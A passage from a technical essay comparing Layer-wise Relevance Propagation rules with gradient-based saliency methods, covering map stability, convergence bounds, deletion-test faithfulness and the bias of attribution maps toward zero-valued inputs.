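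*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares the methods directly by adding a little random noise to test images and correlating each new map with the map of the original image. Gradient maps changed the most. Maps from gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients on the way from a reference image to the real one, changed nearly as much. LRP and Guided Backpropagation maps changed noticeably less. The results don't specify the LRP rule, but it can't have been LRP-0, which is equivalent to gradient × input in a ReLU network. LRP maps changed even less in a network trained for robustness, so part of their remaining instability came from the network.

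So at least one LRP rule gives steadier maps than the gradient. This is because of how the rules handle neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

### A neuron with contributions of +100 and −99

Suppose a neuron receives +100 from one input and −99 from another, so that its total is 1. For every unit of relevance that reaches it from above, the rules pass on these amounts:

| Rule | To the +100 input | To the −99 input | Sum of absolute values |
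|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99 | 199 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 50 | −49.5 | 99.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 2.96 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a neuron's two inputs nearly cancel, LRP-0 turns one unit of relevance into two huge amounts with opposite signs. If the inputs trace back to neighbouring pixels, the map shows a strong positive spot next to a strong negative one, which is speckle. Either spot can look stronger than a pixel that contributed five units through a neuron with no cancellation.

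LRP-ε and LRP-γ both shrink the pair, but for different reasons. The effect of LRP-ε depends on the size of the neuron's total. If the contributions were +10,000 and −9,900, the total would be 100, so an ε of 1 would have little effect and LRP-ε would pass on about 99 and −98. The effect of LRP-γ depends on the ratio between positive and negative contributions, so it would still pass on about 2 and −1. A small ε therefore reduces the relevance passed on by neurons with small totals but barely changes it for neurons with large totals, however much their contributions cancel. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call division by small values the main drawback of existing LRP methods and propose a variant with no constants to tune.

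The same cancellation makes maps unstable. In the three-pixel network, the neuron h1 is barely on for the image (0.51, 0.5, 0) and off for (0.49, 0.5, 0). With the bias term dropped, and with ε used only in the hidden layer, the maps on either side are:

| Rule | Map when h1 is barely on | Map when h1 is off |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2.04, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | (0.34, 0.50, 0) | (0, 0.83, 0) |
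| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.08, 0.96, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Positive-only | (0.04, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

When h1 is barely on, its relevance is only 0.04, but LRP-0 multiplies that by 51 for the first pixel and by −50 for the second. As h1 approaches zero, its relevance shrinks at the same rate as the multipliers grow. The first pixel's relevance therefore stays at about 2 until h1 switches off, then drops abruptly to zero. The other rules limit the multipliers, so the influence of h1 fades out before the neuron switches off. The score only falls from 1.04 to 1, so a map that hardly changes seems to describe this small change better.

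The steadier maps have lost something, though. At (0.51, 0.5, 0), turning the second pixel black raises the score from 1.04 to 2.54. LRP-0 gives the pixel −1, but LRP-γ gives it 0.96 and the positive-only rule gives it 1, the same reversal of sign as at (1, 0.5, 0). (LRP-0 is no more reliable on the other side of the border, where blackening the pixel raises the score by 1.46 and LRP-0 also gives it 1.)

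Whether limiting cancellation counts as noise reduction depends on what the +100 and the −99 represent. They might come from two redundant filters that respond to the same texture and cancel out in every image, in which case a map is better without them. But they might also be strong evidence for the class and nearly equal evidence against it. In that case the decision was close, and a map that shows 1 and 0 hides this. None of the rules can distinguish these cases, because each uses only the contributions.

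### How much γ is enough?

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive how strongly γ limits the cancellation. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions, and let its negative contributions add up to −cP. In the example c is 0.99, and for an active ReLU neuron without a bias term c is always below 1. LRP-γ multiplies the positive part by 1+γ, so for each unit of relevance received, the absolute amounts passed on add up to

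((1+γ)P + cP) / ((1+γ)P − cP) = 1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

For the neuron with +100 and −99, this is 199 at γ = 0, about 41 at γ = 0.04, about 7.4 at γ = 0.3 and 2.96 at γ = 1. Most of the reduction comes from increasing γ from 0 to 0.04.

The neuron with the largest c sets the limit for its layer, and the limits of successive layers multiply. With ten layers, each containing a neuron as bad as this one, the limit would be about 10²³ for LRP-0 and about 52,000 for γ = 1. Real maps stay far below these limits, because relevance would have to pass through the neuron with the largest c in every layer without cancelling. But because the limits multiply, γ still matters more in deep networks.

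To see what γ does, Maess and colleagues computed a map for every output of a network and used the maps as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. If the largest singular value is high, the explanation procedure can greatly amplify small quantities, so they measure stability by the inverse of that value. If all the other values are close to zero, the maps for different outputs are nearly copies of one another, so they measure sensitivity to the output by the combined size of all the singular values.

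The experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 100 handwritten digits with a smaller network. At γ = 0.005, the photograph maps were noisy but specific to the class. At γ = 0.3, they were free of noise but had lost much of the difference between classes. The combined score, stability multiplied by sensitivity, was best at γ = 0.04 on both datasets.

I would not read much into that particular value, and neither do other measures on the same photographs.

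The setting γ = 0.3 did best on both the drop in class score when the highest-scoring pixels are deleted and entropy, which is low when a map concentrates its scores on few pixels. But Maess and colleagues warn that the best setting depends on the measure. Entropy can also understate noise. A barely smoothed gradient map had low entropy despite being plainly unstable, because a few enormous values made the rest of its noise look negligible.

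Their stability measure has a blind spot too, which they acknowledge: it gives a high rating to uniformly grey maps.

The appropriate γ also differs between networks. For Swin-V2-Tiny, an image transformer, the supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and γ = 1000 as an appropriate one, which is 25,000 times the value that suited VGG16.

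### How quickly do averaged maps settle?

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan approach stability through averaging. Someone who averages maps over altered copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, needs to know how many copies are enough. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an answer that depends only on the range of values a pixel's score can take. To keep the average within t of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

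m = range² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

copies. A narrower range means fewer copies. For a network with n layers and an output score normalised to 1, Binder and colleagues prove these limits on the range under LRP-β:

- For β = 0, the positive-only rule, the range is at most 1.
- For β above 0, it is at most 2^(n−1) · (1+2β) · (1+β)^(n−1).

Neither limit contains the network's weights. The corresponding limit for the gradient is

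2 · L^(n−1) · ‖W_n‖ · … · ‖W_1‖

where L is the steepest slope of the activation function and ‖W‖ measures the size of a layer's weights. Doubling all the weights in a ten-layer network multiplies this limit by 1,024 and leaves the limits for LRP-β as they were. Binder and colleagues liken the effect to gradient clipping, a training technique that cuts gradients down to a maximum size.

Independence from the weights is a real difference between the methods, but the guarantees that follow from it are weak. For β = 1 and ten layers, the range is 786,432 times the score, which is too wide to be useful. Even the limit of 1 for the positive-only rule is too loose to tell us much about a single pixel. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and the positive-only rule spreads a total of 1 over them, so the average share is about 0.0000066. With 25 copies, the inequality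 guarantees at 95 per cent confidence that a pixel's average is off by no more than 0.27, which is about 41,000 times the average share. Guaranteeing an error no larger than the average share would take about 42 billion copies. Real maps settle with far fewer, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

The range of LRP-γ also has a proven upper limit if γ is greater than 1 and, at every neuron with some positive input, greater than the square of the ratio of negative to positive contributions. For ten layers, this limit is about 1,600 when γ = 100. As γ grows, the limit falls only to 512, while the rule turns into the positive-only rule, whose range is 1. The proven limit is then at least 512 times the actual range.

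Because these are all upper limits, Binder and colleagues also measured convergence directly. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three networks: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S (a newer convolutional network) and Swin-V2-Tiny. For each image they made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, averaged the maps within each set, and computed the distance between the two averages. They altered each copy either by adding Gaussian noise or by randomly changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They dropped bias terms in the backward pass for LRP-β.

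The table gives results from the 2026 supplement for 25 copies with Gaussian noise. Each entry is the gradient's median distance divided by LRP's, so a number above 1 favours LRP. The number before the slash is for raw maps, and the number after it is for maps scaled to equal length.

| Rule | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2-S | Swin-V2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only (β = 0) | 434 / 1.1 | 1,549 / 1.8 | 10,757 / 1.7 |
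| LRP-β, β = 1 | 68 / 0.5 | 473 / 0.7 | 1,470 / 0.7 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1000 | 405 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 926 / 0.2 |

The large raw ratios mostly reflect the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in a map by 1,000 also divides the distance between two averages by 1,000, but the picture stays the same. The positive-only rule distributes a fixed total, so its scores are tiny, whereas nothing fixes the total of a gradient map. Scaling the maps to equal length removes this difference and leaves only the pattern, which is what a viewer sees once the software has stretched the colours to fit. On ResNet-50, this scaling shrinks a 434-fold advantage to 10 per cent. With β = 1, the LRP averages are twice as far apart as the gradient's.

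The September 2025 version had more favourable figures for the same test on ResNet-50. After scaling, the positive-only rule's advantage fell from 447 to 2.2, and that of β = 1 fell from 69 to 1.0. The figures for LRP-γ changed more between versions. On EfficientNet, with γ = 1000 and raw maps, the ratio was 2,218 in the 2025 version and 0.9 in the 2026 version.

The condition on γ may help explain the poor results for LRP-γ. Binder and colleagues said in 2025 that they had never checked whether it held in their experiments. The condition is easy to meet in a plain ReLU network, since an active neuron's positive contributions normally outweigh its negative ones. Smooth activation functions such as the GELU also let through some signal from neurons whose total is negative. At such a neuron, the negative contributions can be 1+γ times the positive ones, which makes the denominator of LRP-γ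 zero and brings back the problem γ was meant to fix.

The 2026 supplement adds a repair called lifted γ, which raises γ at each neuron to the value the condition requires. With a base γ of 1000, the scaled ratio rises from 0.2 to 1.6 on EfficientNet and from 0.2 to 2.1 on Swin-V2-Tiny. On ResNet-50, the repaired rule gives almost the same figures as the positive-only rule, as expected with such a large γ.

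LRP-β does better when the copies differ in colour and brightness. After scaling, the ratios for 25 copies are 2.0 to 3.8 for the positive-only rule and 1.5 to 2.5 for β = 1. Unrepaired LRP-γ still clearly underperforms, with ratios of 0.2 to 0.3. Colour changes are arguably the more realistic test, because laboratories that analyse tissue images, for example, average predictions over colour variations.

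Binder and colleagues also compared LRP with gradient × input on ResNet-50. This comparison is more informative about the mechanism because gradient × input amounts to LRP-0 with the bias terms kept, so the test in effect compares two members of the same family. With Gaussian noise, 25 copies and scaled maps, the gradient × input averages were 5.5 times as far apart as those of the positive-only rule and 2.4 times as far apart as those of β = 1. This fits the account of cancellation given above. It also means that multiplying by the input makes a map less stable under this kind of noise, and that the positive-only rule has to offset this instability before it can beat the plain gradient.

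Fast convergence is in any case a limited virtue, since even the flat rule would settle almost at once.

### Do LRP maps still need smoothing?

LRP does not seem to remove all noise, because averaging its maps can still improve them. In *SmoothLRP* (2021), Raulf, Däubener and colleagues added weak Gaussian noise to each of 50 copies of an image and averaged the resulting LRP maps. With VGG16 and a widely used photograph of a castle, they saw minor improvements for LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and a composite that uses different rules in different layers. The improvement was easiest to see for LRP-0, as expected from the table of cancelling contributions, and for LRP-ε.

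They then applied the composite to 300 ImageNet images and, judging by eye, reported less background noise in almost all of them. In a survey of six people, respondents tended to prefer the unsmoothed map to the smoothed one when it showed many details and edges, which smoothing often removes. The study gives some reason to think that ordinary LRP maps contain removable noise, but it doesn't measure how much. Averaging also means that, if the rule conserves relevance, the map sums to the average score of the noisy copies, which may differ from the score of the image itself.

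Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add randomness to the network instead, multiplying its weights by random factors close to 1. They compute a map for each altered network and average the maps. They recommend enough noise for the network to lose about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance. To test the method, they pasted handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs, so the background held no information about the class and any score there was misplaced. This is one of the few tests of the third kind of noise, scores on features that don't matter.

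The plain gradient scored 0.73 on how well its map picks out the digit, compared with 0.83 for SmoothGrad, 0.83 for NoiseGrad and 0.84 for the two combined. The maps also changed less under small perturbations. Bykov and colleagues say their method works with any explanation technique, but these results start from the gradient, so they don't show whether LRP maps would improve as much.

The 2026 convergence figures come from averaging LRP maps over copies of the input with Gaussian noise, which is what SmoothLRP does, so they are a newer and larger test of that method. Because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, a scaled ratio of 1.1 on ResNet-50 means that the positive-only rule needs roughly four fifths as many copies as the gradient to converge equally well. A ratio of 0.5 means that LRP-β with β = 1 needs about four times as many. These maps vary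 enough under noise for averaging to make a difference.

Smoothing the gradient may work about as well as switching to LRP. Maess and colleagues compared the methods on a combined score for stability and sensitivity. On ImageNet, the best SmoothGrad setting scored 1.31 and the best LRP-γ setting 1.24. On the handwritten digits, LRP-γ was ahead by 1.18 to 1.00. LRP also takes less computation, because it needs one backward pass per map, while SmoothGrad needed ten in this comparison.

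Some evidence also suggests that the variation removed by averaging carries information. Raulf and colleagues noticed that relevance varied more across noisy copies of an image when the image was an adversarial example. They set a threshold on this variation using 20 ordinary images and their adversarial versions, and with it detected 138 of 253 further adversarial images. For those 138, they turned the 1,000 pixels whose relevance varied most white, repeating the step until the network changed its answer. This recovered the correct label in 44 cases. They used LRP-ε with ε at one billionth, which is practically LRP-0, so the unstable scores came from a rule that does nothing to limit cancellation. The success rate is modest, but the variation could not have helped identify adversarial images if it were pure noise.

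## Are LRP maps more faithful to the model than gradient maps?

A steady, uncluttered map can still be wrong about the network. Suppose a classifier recognises a handwritten 3 and a map colours the whole digit evenly. The map has no speckle and leaves the background blank, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8, which depends on the missing stroke on the left. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to argue that a heatmap needs a better test than how sensible it looks.

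Researchers mostly test faithfulness in two ways. They either delete the inputs that a map ranks highest and measure how the class score changes, or build a task in which they already know which inputs matter.

### Deleting pixels in order of relevance

The deletion test, also called pixel-flipping, sorts the pixels from most to least relevant. It then overwrites them in that order with a placeholder value and records the class score after each step. If x(k) is the image with its k most relevant pixels overwritten, a simple summary of the first K steps is the average score along the way:

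A = (1/(K+1)) · Σ f(x(k)), for k = 0, …, K

A low average means the score fell early, so the map ranked influential pixels first. Only the order of the pixels affects the average, so two maps with very different values can get the same result.

The three-pixel network shows how much the choice of placeholder matters. The table lists the score for the image (1, 0.5, 0) before any deletion and after each of the three steps. The last map multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from white, so it measures contribution relative to a white image.

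| Map | Order | Scores, black placeholder | Scores, white placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only (2, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3, 1.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-0 (4, −1.5, 0) | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 0.5 | 3, 3, 2, 0.5 |
| Gradient × (input − 1): (0, 1.5, 1) | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | 3, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The last map is by far the worst with a black placeholder and the best with a white one. Painting the first pixel white changes nothing because it is already white. Choosing a placeholder therefore also means choosing a reference image, and the test favours maps that share that reference.

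The positive-only rule scores better than LRP-0 on the deletion test with both placeholders, although it gives the second pixel the wrong sign. With the black placeholder, the test blackens the first pixel first, which switches h1 off, so the second pixel has no activation left to reduce. Deleting pixels in sequence can give a good score to a map that treats evidence against the class as evidence for it, so a good score is weak evidence that a map's signs are correct.

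### The first large comparison

Samek, Binder and colleagues used the deletion test to compare three kinds of map. They ran it on regions of colour photographs from two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places, and from ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set.

- The gradient map gave each pixel the size of its gradient, taken over the three colour channels.
- Deconvolution, an older form of modified backpropagation, applied a ReLU to the backward signal at each layer.
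- LRP appeared in three versions: LRP-β with β = 1, LRP-ε with ε = 0.01, and LRP-ε with ε = 100. The constants came from Bach and colleagues, and nobody tuned them for the test.

Their main result was that LRP explained the classifier's decisions better than either alternative, both on visual inspection and in the deletion test.

This was good evidence that LRP ranks regions better than the size of the gradient does, but much weaker evidence that LRP's rules are the reason. Overwriting a region is a large change, and the gradient describes the effect of small ones, so a method that estimates contribution has an advantage. Gradient × input shares some of this advantage. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan remark in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that gradient × input and its smoothed version are often notably more faithful than the squared gradient.

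Samek and colleagues instead argued that the on-off switch at every ReLU makes the gradient map jumpy and local. They expected LRP to pick up larger structures because its backward pass has no such switch. But this can't explain how LRP-ε behaves when ε is very small, because the rule is then practically gradient × input and jumps wherever the gradient does. Their setting of ε = 0.01 was probably close to this case, so the LRP maps in their comparison may well have included some that were practically gradient × input.

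### Tests with a known answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests maps without deletion. It uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects, with questions such as what colour a particular object is. Because a program drew each scene, the pixels belonging to the object in question are known, and a map can be checked against them.

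One of the marks is relevance rank accuracy. If the target region has K pixels, it is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region. The benchmark reports these averages for questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | All correct answers | Probability above 0.99999 | More than 1,000 target pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
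| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

LRP did best, but most of its lead over Integrated Gradients disappeared when the target was large. Excitation Backprop, which passes its signal down through positive weights only, did almost as well as LRP. The LRP rule used here was probably the positive-only rule, which Samek, Arras and colleagues chose for a network of the same kind. If so, the two best methods are nearly the same, and their advantage seems to come from leaving out negative contributions.

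A second measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the target region. For questions about colour, LRP put an average of 87 per cent of its relevance on the right object. When every object in the scene counted as a target, the figure was 96 per cent, so very little relevance went to the empty background.

The drawing program can identify what the question requires, but not how the network answered it. A network could answer correctly with the help of a neighbouring object, and a faithful map would then score lower. Counting only correct answers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

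*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* takes its known answer from physics. It uses the Lorenz-63 system, a much-studied model of chaotic flow with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A small ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to forecast the state of this system 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The system's equations give the exact derivative of each forecast variable with respect to each starting value, which is the physical counterpart of the gradient map. Multiplying this derivative by the starting value gives the counterpart of gradient × input, which the study also uses as its reference for LRP.

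The study tested three versions of LRP. One used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two did the same except in the next-to-last layer, where one used LRP-γ and the other used the positive-only rule.

Over 500 sampled states, LRP-ε and LRP-γ scores had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input scores. For the positive-only version the correlation was 0.68, even though only one layer had changed. Excluding that version, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the same kind of method, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference built for another kind. By this test neither the plain gradient nor LRP is more faithful, because each is fairly accurate only for the quantity it is meant to measure.

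The test can't show that LRP improves on gradient × input, because its reference for LRP is the gradient × input formula with the true derivatives. Rules score well by staying close to that formula, so the positive-only rule's poor result partly reflects the choice of reference. Regardless of the reference, the rule is a concern here because weather and climate depend on a balance between opposing influences, such as forcing and dissipation, and dropping the opposing side distorts that balance.

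Another complication is that the equations describe the Lorenz system, not the network. The maps agreed least with the equations in the calm parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without having learned the right sensitivities. A map that disagrees with the equations there may still be faithful to the network.

### What the scores reward

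The deletion test has a more basic problem than the choice of placeholder. A photograph with grey squares on it is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the class score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Replacing each region with a blurred copy of itself helps somewhat, since it keeps the colours and removes the texture. The problem is worse in scientific data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that physical laws link the variables of a weather state, so changing one alone can produce a state that could never occur. The study suggests changing linked variables as a group.

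*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports some odd rankings of saliency methods. Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network into two parts that never decrease when an input increases, and whose difference equals the original network. They compute maps from these parts and compare them with maps from other methods, including the well-known LRP-γ (with γ = 0.25), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The comparison uses photographs from ImageNet-S, which supplies outlines of the objects.

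The following table gives some of their figures for VGG16. Localisation measures how much of the map's score lies on the object, and the deletion score covers the first 5 per cent of pixels. Higher is better for both.

| Map | Localisation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The object's outline, filled in | 1.00 | 0.091 |
| Random scores | 0.43 | 0.203 |
| LRP-γ, followed down to the pixels | 0.62 | 0.218 |
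| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.262 |
| LRP-γ, stopped at layer 14 | 0.58 | 0.279 |
| Guided Backprop, stopped at layer 2 | 0.63 | 0.281 |
| SplitCAM, their own method, at layer 14 | 0.54 | 0.303 |

A perfect outline of the object does less than half as well on the deletion test as random numbers. A likely reason is that random deletion spoils the texture of the whole picture, while deleting 5 per cent of the pixels from one solid area leaves most of the object intact. If that is right, the test favours speckled maps, which makes it hard to use as evidence that removing speckle improved a map. The pixel-level LRP result also looks poor, since 0.218 is barely above chance.

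The order changes on ResNet18, a smaller residual network, where LRP-γ at the first layer has the highest deletion score of all the maps, at 0.213, against 0.167 for Integrated Gradients and 0.147 for random scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* claims in its abstract that its new methods improve on the state of the art in every category of measure on both networks. Their best deletion score on ResNet18 is 0.168, well below that of ordinary LRP-γ, though they lead narrowly on a related measure called selectivity (3.50 against 3.55, where lower is better). The claim can still be true, because a category can contain several measures and a method needs to win only one of them.

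The measures that Maess and colleagues used gave different best settings in other tests as well as for LRP-γ on photographs. For SmoothGrad on photographs, the best noise level was 0.32 by the combined score for stability and sensitivity, 0.1 by deletion and 0.03 by entropy, a tenfold range. For LRP-γ on handwritten digits, the best γ was 0.04 by the combined score, 0.07 by deletion and 0.10 by entropy.

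*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) states that people often neglect to search for good parameters and that the available quality measures partly contradict one another. In any comparison with a gradient method, LRP may therefore score worse only because its rule was not tuned.

### Which gradient method does LRP beat?

There is fairly good evidence that LRP maps show which regions the score depends on more faithfully than plain gradient maps do. The 2015 comparison covered three large collections of photographs, and its LRP constants were not tuned to the test. Much of LRP's advantage probably comes from measuring contribution instead of sensitivity. The Lorenz results favour the gradient for showing how a small change would affect the output.

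It is harder to show that LRP is more faithful than gradient × input, because the argument has to rest on the LRP rules themselves. Some of the best evidence is indirect. The 2026 supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* uses deletion curves to compare settings of LRP-β and of LRP-γ without the "lifted" repair on ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny, with each curve averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Faithfulness gets worse when β is too high or γ is too low.

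The curves compare settings of LRP's own constants and include no gradient baseline, but they offer indirect evidence about gradient × input. In a ReLU network, gradient × input is LRP-γ with γ = 0, and it behaves like LRP-β with a very large β wherever contributions nearly cancel. If faithfulness falls steadily as γ decreases and as β increases, gradient × input should be at the least faithful end of both curves. Maess and colleagues also describe gradient × input as noisy and poor on benchmarks, and report that a very small γ gives poor results.

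This inference is clearest for ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs. The other two networks have smooth activation functions, so a low γ can also fail there because of near-zero denominators. LRP with a γ of 10, which was too low for Swin-V2-Tiny, is also far from gradient × input. A suitable LRP-γ or LRP-β is probably more faithful than gradient × input in deep image classifiers, at least as measured by deletion tests, but in the small Lorenz network the two methods gave nearly the same scores.

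Smoothed gradients are the strongest of the three alternatives. Maess and colleagues compared them with LRP-γ, using the best setting of each method. They applied LRP-γ in the first three blocks of layers of VGG16 and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. They deleted the top 5 per cent of pixels and filled each gap from the surrounding pixels, which disrupts the image less than a black square does. The table gives the median area under the deletion curve for 100 images, where lower is better.

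| Method | Photographs, VGG16 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ | 4.81 | 3.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.81 | 5.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.03 | 4.58 |
| Shapley value sampling | not tested | 3.49 |

On photographs, LRP-γ and SmoothGrad tie exactly. On digits, LRP wins by a wide margin and nearly matches Shapley value sampling, a much slower method that averages the effect of removing each pixel over many random orders. The digit network was deliberately made deeper than the task needed so that it would be hard to explain, and one would expect limiting the cancellation to help most in such a network. But LRP also had more chances to find a good setting. Maess and colleagues tried 80 values of γ on the digits, while on the photographs they tried 11 values of γ and four noise levels for SmoothGrad.

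For ordinary photographs, these results give no reason to think that LRP is more faithful than a well-smoothed gradient, though LRP takes less computation. Maess and colleagues did not include the smoothed gradient multiplied by the input, which would be a fairer comparison because, like LRP, it measures contribution.

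## Does LRP overlook dark or zero-valued inputs?

LRP and gradient × input both take each pixel's value into account when measuring its contribution. If black has the value 0, a black pixel can therefore score 0 however much the network relies on it. Brocki and Chung trace this input bias to the final multiplication in Rectified Gradient, and they say LRP has it too. LRP has the bias under some rules but not others, depending mostly on which rule the user picks for the pixel layer.

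### Three experiments on Rectified Gradient

Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette and put a black square on a random half of them. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers to tell the two halves apart, and it reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on test images. The two groups differ only in the square, so an accurate saliency map has to mark it. Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside the square a score of zero.

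The zeros follow from the multiplication by the input, but the experiment is useful because it provides a case where zero is clearly wrong. The network may have relied mainly on the edges of the square, including the brighter pixels just outside it. But those edges also include the dark pixels just inside the square, which scored zero.

Their second experiment used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. They measured how closely each celebrity face's list matched a list representing "eyeglasses" and mapped that similarity back to the pixels. On faces with sunglasses, Rectified Gradient highlighted the area around the glasses and suppressed the dark glasses themselves.

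Rescaling the pixels so that black is no longer zero only moves the bias to another shade, as the third experiment shows. ImageNet classifiers often take pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, which puts zero at a middle grey. When Brocki and Chung ran ResNet50 on photographs of great grey owls, the grey plumage got the suppressed scores. A plot of scores against pixel values showed the same dip around zero.

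They propose dropping the final multiplication. The square, the glasses and the owls then show up much better. However, without the multiplication the map no longer estimates contribution, so the fix partly changes what the map measures.

All three experiments test Rectified Gradient. The paper extends the criticism to LRP only by argument, in a sentence that names LRP as a variant of the same multiplication. That argument is easy to check against LRP's rules, and others have made it independently. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) observes that LRP-ε cannot assign relevance to a zero input and calls this "an obvious sign of bias". This matters for any network whose inputs are zeros and ones, where a 0 can be as informative as a 1.

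### Which LRP rules have the blind spot

LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-β and LRP-γ all compute an input's share of relevance from its contribution, which is its value times a weight. If a pixel's value is 0, all of its contributions are 0. The constants don't change this, because ε only changes the denominator, while β and γ only rescale contributions.

In the three-pixel network with the image (1, 0.5, 0), the third pixel is black. Its gradient is −1, but all four rules give it a relevance of 0, even though changing it to white switches off h2 and lowers the score from 3 to 2.

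Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value makes black −0.5, mid-grey 0 and white 0.5. The bias terms, which would normally have to change to compensate, can stay as they are because the weights going into each hidden neuron add up to zero. The same picture is now (0.5, 0, −0.5), both hidden neurons still equal 1, and the score is still 3. The gradient is also unchanged, but gradient × input becomes (2, 0, 0.5). The third pixel now has a nonzero attribution, while the grey second pixel's attribution has dropped to zero.

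The table adds a third coding, in which white is zero. LRP-0 equals gradient × input because it keeps the bias term, which the positive-only rule drops.

| Shade with the value 0 | LRP-0 | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (4, −1.5, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Mid-grey | (2, 0, 0.5) | (2, 0, 1) |
| White | (0, 1.5, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |

The picture, the score and the hidden activations are the same in every row. Under LRP-0, the first pixel goes from most important to irrelevant, and the second changes sign. Under the positive-only rule, the second and third pixels swap relevance scores between the first two rows. A reader who doesn't know how the pixels were scaled can't tell which of these maps they are looking at.

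The problem also affects pixels close to zero. LRP-0 scores a pixel by multiplying its gradient by its value, so when black is encoded as zero, very dark pixels get very small scores. If the network's pixel values are centred on zero, mid-tone pixels get the small scores instead.

An older comparison comes close to showing the bias in LRP itself. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tested LRP-β and LRP-ε on networks that detected handwritten digits, with black pixels set to −0.5 and white pixels to 1.5. With some settings, LRP put negative relevance on the black areas. They listed this as an artefact but didn't explain it. The pixel values would explain it, because a value of −0.5 turns every positive weight into evidence against the digit. If black had been zero, the same areas would have received zero relevance.

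### Shifting every pixel by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned re-encoding into a formal test. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. If m is the shift, each neuron in the first layer gets a new bias term:

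b_new = b − Σ_i w_i m_i

This cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights, the same activations and gradients for the same picture, and the same accuracy of 98.3 per cent. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

| Method | Same map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | yes |
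| Gradient × input | no |
| LRP-0 | no |
| Integrated Gradients, reference image of zeros | no |
| Integrated Gradients, reference image of the darkest value in the data | yes |
| PatternAttribution | yes |

PatternAttribution, a related method, estimates its reference from the covariance of the training data. Kindermans and colleagues report that LRP fails the test, but the rule they ran is LRP-0. LRP-ε, LRP-β and LRP-γ must also fail if they are used at the pixel layer, because they too multiply by the pixel value. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't make LRP-0 pass.

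On MNIST, the shift moves the black background from 0 to −1 and the white strokes from 1 to 0. LRP-0 therefore assigns no relevance to fully white strokes in the second network, even though the strokes form the digit.

Kindermans and colleagues then used the same weakness to forge an explanation. The shift need not be equal for all pixels, as long as it is the same for every image. If g is the gradient for one chosen image x, and s is the map the forger wants, the shift

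m_i = s_i / g_i − x_i

makes gradient × input equal to s. In the three-pixel network, a forger might want all 3 points to fall on the black third pixel. The formula gives a shift of (−1, −0.5, −3), so the image becomes (0, 0, −3). With bias terms of 1 for h1 and −2 for h2, the hidden neurons and the score are as before, and gradient × input is (0, 0, 3).

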